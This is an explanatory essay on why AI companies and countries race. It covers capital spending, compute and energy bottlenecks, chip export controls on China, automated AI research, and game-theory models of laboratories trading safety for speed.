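Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Totals vary with what analysts include. For 2026, EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

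China has much less computing capacity than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure doesn't measure spending, and Chinese companies might well spend more if they could get more good chips. Government programmes can also be small compared with the American companies' budgets. The European Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026), which is less than Alphabet spends in a quarter.

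Tullock's formula can also be used in reverse to estimate roughly how large a prize would justify this spending. If four equal competitors spend $730 billion between them, the implied winner's advantage is about $970 billion. If they spend another $1 trillion in 2027 and the contest then ends, it rises to about $2.3 trillion. Stock markets already value individual technology companies at similar amounts.

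Someone expecting lasting dominance over the world economy would choose a far larger V. At $100 trillion, each of the four should spend nearly $19 trillion, which no company could raise. The spending so far could therefore come from people who expect dominance and have reached the limit of what lenders and suppliers will provide, or equally from people who expect a very profitable business.

### What executives give as their reasons

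On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, an analyst asked managers whether the industry might soon have built too much. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that for the company "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that any surplus infrastructure would have a long life and many uses elsewhere in the business. By the time Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quoted the remark in October 2026, Alphabet was spending about four times as much per quarter, so a mistake would cost far more.

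Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the same comparison in September 2025 but gave a different reason. He told a podcast that wasting "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). If superintelligence proved possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history.

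Pichai's reason would hold if AI turned out to be an ordinary, useful technology. Zuckerberg's depends on superintelligence, although he does not seem to want one company to own it. In August 2026, he argued for distributing it widely and letting everyone direct it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund in plan to bring superintelligence* (2026).

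Data centres take years to build, so a company that waits for proof of demand may find that a rival has already taken the customers. In an October 2026 interview, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic conceded in December 2025 that every company in the field, including his own, risked overextending itself. Kiplinger reports that he blamed competition between companies and with "authoritarian adversaries" for "a lot of pressure to push things".

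In September 2026 Sam Altman said he was worried about the world's plans to build computing capacity, but not about OpenAI's. This is to be expected in a contest, where a company can believe that the industry as a whole is spending too much and still see no reason to cut its own budget. Executives also have to defend these budgets to investors, so their statements are better evidence of what they think will persuade than of their private motives.

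### How much of the spending does dominance explain?

Ordinary profit can explain much of the spending. Lake reports that Google's cloud business, which rents computing and AI to other companies, increased its revenue by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.8 billion, and more than tripled its operating profit, to $8.8 billion. Porat said that Alphabet still could not meet demand. Amazon, the largest spender, puts most of its money into its own cloud business, which it expects to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That business can earn money whichever AI laboratory is ahead. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when reporting third-quarter results.

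Google also sells its AI chips to a direct competitor. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) listed big sales to OpenAI and Oracle among the news of late October. A company certain that the winner would take everything would be reluctant to sell a rival chips that could help it win. However, according to a summary of Alphabet's July earnings call in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), managers said that Google's chips go first to developing AGI, and then to its products and outside customers. Selling chips to a rival is compatible with putting AGI first if Google expects AGI to be very valuable but does not expect it to end competition.

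Companies also spend to defend the business they already have. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that revenue from Search and related services had grown by 17%. By early November, however, Rike and Buchanan reported that Search's growth had slowed and that OpenAI put its own search traffic at 20% of Google's. For Google, then, V includes the advertising income it could lose, and the risk of losing it would be a powerful reason to spend even if AI never gave anyone dominance.

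Formal models do not settle how much the prize drives spending. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research into stronger AI. Gan assumes that the laboratories put half their computing power into that research, and asks what incentives would lead them to do so. Impatience for the reward and each laboratory's disregard for the danger it creates for the others supply only about a tenth of the incentive needed. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the prize. But Gan sets the strength of that contest to whatever value produces the assumed half, and leaves income from customers out of the laboratories' goals. The model therefore shows how strong the desire to win would have to be if ordinary business played no part.

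Easy access to financing has helped drive spending. According to Rike and Buchanan, the chipmaker Broadcom arranged and backed a $63 billion financing package so that Anthropic could buy Broadcom's chips, and SpaceX raised $40 billion from the investment firm Apollo for chips. But investors' enthusiasm does not appear to be the main cause, because companies did not cut back when it faded. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 6% the day after it raised its spending plans in July 2026, but it went ahead with them. At the end of October, AFP's *Wall Street tech rout deepens on doubts over AI spending* (2026) described Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon as determined to keep spending while investors grew impatient for returns. Microsoft did lower its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

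A few days later, on 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The big companies had announced their spending plans before the fall, so those plans are not evidence of how they will respond to it. Their existing businesses bring in enough cash for them to keep spending for some time without investors' approval. The laboratories depend more on outside investors, and OpenAI's autumn funding round fell well short of its $30 billion target.

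Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That was only slightly more than Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. They might pay that for a one-in-five chance at a prize worth almost $9 trillion, or for a reliable share of a large and growing market, so the price does not show whether they expect one winner. The price has also been unstable. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December.

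This spending rests on profits that are mostly still to come. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying boom in share prices, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Railway and internet companies also built far ahead of demand, though few of their investors expected global dominance, so the gap between AI's modest economic gains and companies' enormous budgets doesn't necessarily mean that they are paying for dominance.

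Expected profit and the defence of existing businesses seem enough to explain most of the four largest companies' spending. The hope of dominance probably matters more at the laboratories, especially, if Mallaby is right, at Anthropic. Either motive creates much the same pressure to match a rival's spending, because Tullock's formula depends on the size of the prize, V, and not on its source.

### Why slowing down costs more once the money is committed

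Companies have promised far more than they have spent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI*, reports Bloomberg's tally of future commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which includes $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is more than $800 billion, and some of the leases last 30 years. The companies count commitments differently, and some of the money is for things other than AI, such as films, music and Meta's consumer gadgets. But the tally leaves out existing leases and debts, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

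Such contracts can raise what a company would lose by slowing down. Suppose a company expects $100 billion of data-centre leases to bring in $150 billion in revenue. If it drops the project before signing, it loses $50 billion in expected profit. After signing, it owes the $100 billion either way, so dropping the project loses it the $150 billion in revenue, less whatever it can earn by subletting the buildings. Equipment adds to the pressure to continue. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure and generally have useful lives of six years, so a year of standing idle uses up a sixth of that time.

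Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also have less spare cash than they did. By Fitzgerald's count, they had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They can probably survive a disappointing year or two. A laboratory with a smaller business and large fixed payments has less room, because it needs fast-growing sales to meet its bills and has relied on better models to produce them. Rike and Buchanan describe the computing commitments in Anthropic's share-offering documents as "enormous". Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September to pace frontier AI development, but these commitments would make it very expensive for the company to slow down alone.

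Shareholders have conflicting interests. Those who sold Alphabet in July wanted it to spend less, and they might welcome a rule that held every company back. But Anthropic's share price is based on expectations of years of rapid growth, and news of a long pause would probably reduce both the price and the wealth of employees and founders. Many people outside the industry would also lose money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI and that a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. That gives governments a reason to keep the boom going. Furman's figures suggest that a slowdown in building would directly reduce output by less than the alarm in the markets would imply, since most of the money goes on imports.

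A laboratory could slow its research without leaving data centres empty. It could move chips from developing stronger models to serving customers with its existing ones, and so continue to pay its bills. In Gan's model, cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing power would free a quarter of all the chips to serve customers. The cut would lengthen the period between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, but only from 18 months to about 22, because the total supply of computing power continues to grow. A longer delay would need deeper cuts, and a laboratory that made them alone might lose its customers to a rival with a better model.

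## How the spending removes bottlenecks, and where it does not

The race argument assumes that competitors can turn money into better AI, so a large enough prize will overcome any obstacle. A company can end some shortages within weeks by outbidding others for chips or engineers. When the whole industry lacks factories or power lines, money can pay for new ones, but building them takes years. For a few obstacles, no one can set a price or a date, because removing them depends on a technical breakthrough or on the consent of people who live beside a building site.

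### Electricity and the grid

Earlier in 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the largest technology companies' capital spending to rise by 75% that year, but it barely changed its year-old forecast of data centres' electricity use. It still expected them to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, roughly double the 485 TWh of 2025, because equipment shortages had made faster growth less likely. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, put the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh. The forecast had risen by about 5%, far less than spending had.

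Even 950 TWh would be only about 3% of the world's electricity, but delivering so much of it to a few places quickly is difficult. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the 93 large AI sites in the November outlook had a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly Britain's peak demand. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than all present users draw at their peak. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland among the places where plans far exceed what the grid can support, though not all of those projects will go ahead.

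IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for a grid connection worldwide, including wind farms and batteries as well as data centres. Part of the remedy is a change of rules, which technology companies can lobby for but cannot buy. Up to 1,600 GW could join the grid in the near term if operators got more out of existing lines and regulators allowed more flexible connections, for example for data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

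New equipment takes longer. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) put the main bottlenecks, including gas turbines, transformers and new transmission lines, on a timeline marked from two to six years. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait for the grid. Kauf counted 47 GW of these projects, of which about a fifth had begun clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images. A 1 GW data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity, which adds to the demand for turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. The agency therefore doubts that large projects will get power any sooner this way, and it expects onsite gas to supply only 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

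AI can improve faster than its electricity supply grows, because the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Developers have used much of the saving on agents and video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. A laboratory whose power supply grows slowly can still build much better systems, but it will have less electricity to run them than a rival with a better grid connection.

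### Memory and chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. In a step called advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts both on another piece of silicon that links them through thousands of very fine wires. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now especially scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The richest buyers can secure much of the supply. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, takes 52% of the world's HBM output in 2026. But even Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027 because memory is expensive and scarce.

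The shortage has slowed growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia produces in 2026 will have as much computing power as 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It expects that figure to reach nearly 100 million for the chips produced in 2028, partly because Nvidia will make more chips and partly because each one will be more powerful. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also plans to make its largest chip packages about two and a half times bigger over the same two years.

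Shortages of this kind can intensify the race. If one company has ordered a memory stack or a turbine, its rivals cannot have it, so each has a reason to order early and to order more than it currently needs. That lengthens the queue for everyone. It also discourages companies from slowing down, because a company that cancels its orders loses its place.

### Neighbours and permits

Kauf found that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many residents object to the centres because they fear higher electricity bills and environmental damage. More spending can increase this opposition because it brings more and larger sites. Kitson's report on the November outlook gives another reason to object, a projected 70% rise in data centres' carbon dioxide emissions by 2030.

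The federal government has promised faster permits, but these do nothing to reassure people living near data centres. Regulators could do more to reassure them by making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause. The IEA thinks new demand can lower prices in regions with spare power, because more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. Where supply is tight, new demand can raise prices. Nobody can say how long it takes to win local consent, and an election can undo it, as investors feared after the midterms.

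Local consent has been less of an obstacle in China, at least around Huawei's big data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), satellite images show that villages there have been cleared to make way for the buildings. China's main difficulty is getting enough chips to fill such data centres.

### Export controls, a bottleneck created by a rival

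China builds power plants quickly, which could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States, as Yew and Wen (2026) explain in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of China's data centres at over 24 GW, more than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, compared with 56 GW in the United States. These figures include data centres that do little AI work. The US lead in AI computing power is much wider, largely because the US government restricts sales to China of advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the smallest transistors.

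Export controls on advanced chips are the clearest case of a bottleneck that money does not remove. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the bans on advanced chips instead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are aimed at advanced AI, and that chips are only the means.

Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. To make the estimate, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, and then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*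 (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, but neither comes close to Colossus 2.

China is further behind in the national figures than in the comparison of single sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and each is much weaker. By Epoch AI's median estimates, most also depend on foreign memory or on a slower substitute for HBM.

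| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

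Smuggling can weaken the export controls but probably cannot defeat them. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would cost more than $40 billion and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Complete Nvidia computers also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was taking place (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Estimates of Huawei's production therefore understate the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, by an unknown amount because nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled machines.

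The controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. The country's main memory maker, CXMT, devoted 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Analysts cited by Epoch AI expect 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Software is improving too. Huawei's engineers once failed to get a DeepSeek model through training on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but every laboratory that has to use Huawei's chips helps the company find faults in them. Demand in China is so strong that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips around the world, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei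 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

More memory will not solve the problem of weaker chips. Without the best lithography machines, China's leading chipmaker can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese versions of those machines will be ready before 2030. China can hire more engineers to work on them, but that does not guarantee success by a given year. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

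Despite all this, China's best models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best publicly available American one by about three months. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Michael Parekh attributes this to Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented in nearby countries, and to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November the US government and American laboratories acted against all three. If Parekh is right, the gap should widen during 2027. If it doesn't, Chinese laboratories have probably learned to make better use of the resources they have.

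So far, the controls have reduced China's computing power much more than the quality of its best models. They have also influenced how China uses AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) links the country's emphasis on cheap models and wide deployment to these constraints. This supports the suspicion that China's apparent lack of interest in racing to superintelligence is partly a matter of necessity.

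A government can also remove a bottleneck it imposed. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so three million would fill about 37 sites like Horinger. IFP estimates that unrestricted sales could shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. It adds that, if supplies are tight, each H200 made for China would use memory and packaging that could have gone into a better chip for the United States or its allies. American chip sellers and laboratories therefore have different interests in the controls, even though they are on the same side of the race.

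### Training data

AI laboratories have used much of the public text on the internet, and people add to it slowly. They can buy access to private archives or pay experts to write examples, but neither source comes close to the volume of the web. AI can also generate training material. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Generating and checking millions of attempts takes a lot of computing power, so laboratories that make up for scarce data this way need more chips.

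There is little sign that data held back the leading laboratories in 2026. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation group METR calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The result comes from one company and covers only code, the kind of text that AI can most easily produce and check. Data may still run short in subjects with no clear right answer.

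### Using AI to replace scarce researchers

Very few people know how to design and train the most advanced models. A company can hire them from a rival within weeks, but that doesn't increase the industry's supply, and training new experts takes years. The laboratories have responded by automating as much of the work as they can.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own systems, but it is clearly using a great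 deal of computing power to make each researcher more productive.

METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in skilled human working hours, for the AI to have a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now up to 27 hours for public models. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach a full working month, about 170 hours, by the autumn of 2027.

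OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas METR's result implies the same success rate on tasks of 27 hours. METR's tasks have checkable answers, while work inside a laboratory often has an unclear goal and relies on undocumented code and habits. The comparison is rough, because the systems and the scoring also differ, but it suggests that AI will take longer to replace a researcher than METR's trend implies. That does not mean progress is slow, since OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months.

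OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When the company described its progress in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### When experiments become the limit

A researcher who has an idea for training a better model usually has to test it, and the test needs chips. A thousand automated researchers would have a thousand times as many ideas but would have to share the same data centres, and running them would also take up some of the chips. Automation might therefore end the shortage of researchers but leave too few chips to test their ideas.

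Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula that combines two inputs. Let L be the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and C the computing power available for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of research is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). A low elasticity means extra researchers help little without extra chips. The table shows how much faster research would become if labour grew enormously while computing power stayed the same.

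| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times faster | 2.0 times faster | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times faster | 10.9 times faster | 16 |
| 1 | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | none |

Nobody knows the right value for AI research, and a modest difference in it separates a doubling of speed from an explosion. Those who expect a low value point out that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so only expensive experiments can show whether they work at scale. But better researchers might choose experiments more wisely, learn more from each, or find ways to train a model with fewer chips. Needing fewer chips would raise C without a new data centre.

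The recent fall in OpenAI's prediction error is some evidence that experiments have not yet become a hard limit. But the company's computing power was also growing, and the published record does not separate the effect of that growth from the effect of better ideas. If computing power becomes the limit, AI research will advance roughly as fast as the supply of chips, memory and electricity allows. Nvidia's expected output for 2028 is about four times that of 2026, so research would still advance quickly by the standards of most industries.

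Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining bottlenecks will last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. AI research needs costly experiments, and a drug or a factory process needs physical tests that take months or years however clever the researcher is.

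The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. The slow adoption of new technology supports the later date, since full automation includes jobs that need robots, licences or customers' trust. AI can still transform research well before it can do everything else.

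Even this forecast leaves a strong incentive to race. In Tullock's contest, a one-in-five chance that the prize exists cuts spending to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. At Erdil's odds, the amount each of four companies should spend on a $100 trillion prize would fall from nearly $19 trillion to about $3.75 trillion, still far more than any of them can raise.

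## Why competitors accept risks they would rather avoid

Safety work takes up many of the chips, researchers and months that a laboratory could otherwise use to make its AI more capable. A laboratory that tests a new model for three more months may give up three months of its lead. Its managers may want to avoid a disaster and still cut the testing short, because they expect a rival to go ahead anyway. Researchers have built several models of when this is a competitor's best choice. The answers depend mainly on who would suffer the harm and how much of it one competitor could prevent by being careful.

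### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

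A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But the team also adds ε/n to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. These effects balance when

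s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own AI, but a small cut in safety still buys the same improvement in its chances. A larger μ makes everyone more careful, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of a disaster under their formulas when μ = 1. At that value, a team with no skill that takes no precautions would tie with the most skilled team taking every precaution.

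| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger rises with more teams, with greater enmity between them, and, more surprisingly, with more knowledge of how skilled they are. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When every team's skill is public, the leader drops its precautions if a rival is close behind, though it can be careful if its lead is large.

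Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If skill matters much more than precautions (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams had little idea who was ahead, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Laboratories now know much more about one another because they can compare benchmark scores and released models, though they can't compare the systems that rivals keep to themselves. If the model in the 2013 paper is right, this knowledge makes a close race more dangerous. Secrecy is not an easy remedy, because it also makes it harder for teams to build trust. The paper recommends merging teams, sharing discoveries and choosing lines of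 research in which cutting corners brings little extra speed.

The percentages are only illustrations, because nobody can measure μ or e. The model's teams also know exactly how much safety they are giving up, which no real laboratory does, and they cannot choose to stay out of the race.

### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the decision to race. Two countries each choose between developing AGI cautiously and accelerating, which means moving resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A. The other can still adopt AGI later, so it receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x,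 which is below one half.

If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c. This represents dangers such as misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, or a war between great powers. Accelerating improves a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), so it is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of danger.

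| Choices | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| The country accelerates, its rival is cautious | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| The country is cautious, its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |

When c is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. By accelerating, a country gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival also accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been cautious.

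When c is 25, a country that accelerates alone gets 51 instead of 60, so joint caution becomes stable and the race becomes a coordination game.

It also remains stable for both countries to race. A country whose rival is accelerating gets 35 if it accelerates too and 19 if it does not. The difference is 16, as it was when the danger was smaller, because the country bears c either way. Raising c to 1,000 would make racing ruinous for both countries, but either would still be 16 worse off if it alone stopped accelerating.

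This result depends on RAND's assumption that both countries suffer the harm c once either accelerates, even if the cautious one builds AGI first. Armstrong and his co-authors instead assume that only the winner's precautions matter. Under their assumption, a cautious country in the RAND example would have a 30% chance of beating a racing rival and preventing the harm. If c exceeded about 53, caution would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so racing would no longer be stable.

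In this example, a country facing a racing rival should be cautious if caution lowers its own expected harm by more than 16. A developer with a long lead might achieve that reduction. One of several laboratories a few months apart probably could not, because another would soon build whatever it held back.

The incentive also depends on the other numbers. If accelerating hardly improves a country's chances, so that x is 0.45, the threshold falls from 16 to 4. It also falls to 4 if the loser gets 80 instead of 20. Someone who expects AGI to spread quickly, or thinks haste causes setbacks, should therefore expect less racing. Abraham and colleagues mention one such setback, in which accidents turn the public against AI and slow the country that was hurrying.

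They also assume that the two governments agree about the danger, but a race will continue if even one of them thinks the danger is small. If one government thinks c is 25 and the other thinks it is 10, the less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does, and the more worried one will then do better to accelerate too.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

A bigger disaster should make people more careful, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that in a race to deploy AGI it may not. Let V be the value of AGI to the side that deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each side suffers damage D. When the winner takes everything, the side that deploys can expect

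πV − (1 − π)D − I

and its rival can expect

−(1 − π)D

The difference between them is πV − I. The damage cancels out because a side that waits while its rival deploys is exposed to the same catastrophe.

Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. Going first is then better than going second whenever V is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected return only when V is above 37.5. The suicide region lies between those values. If V is 30, for example, a company that deploys can expect to lose 6. It deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival deployed first, even though nobody would lose anything if nobody deployed.

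If D rises to 1,000, going first still beats going second at any V above 12.5, but a positive return requires a V above 262.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to avoid the damage, so greater destruction makes an attack less attractive.

The argument works only if each side is confident that the other is about to deploy. Suppose the company in the example thinks its rival may wait, and neither would lose anything if both waited. With D at 100, the company should deploy if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 30%. With D at 1,000, that threshold rises to 93%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a company that is unsure what its rival will do. The paper assumes the rival will accelerate because it models a race already under way, so its conclusion applies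 best to the final stage of a race in which each side expects the other to deploy.

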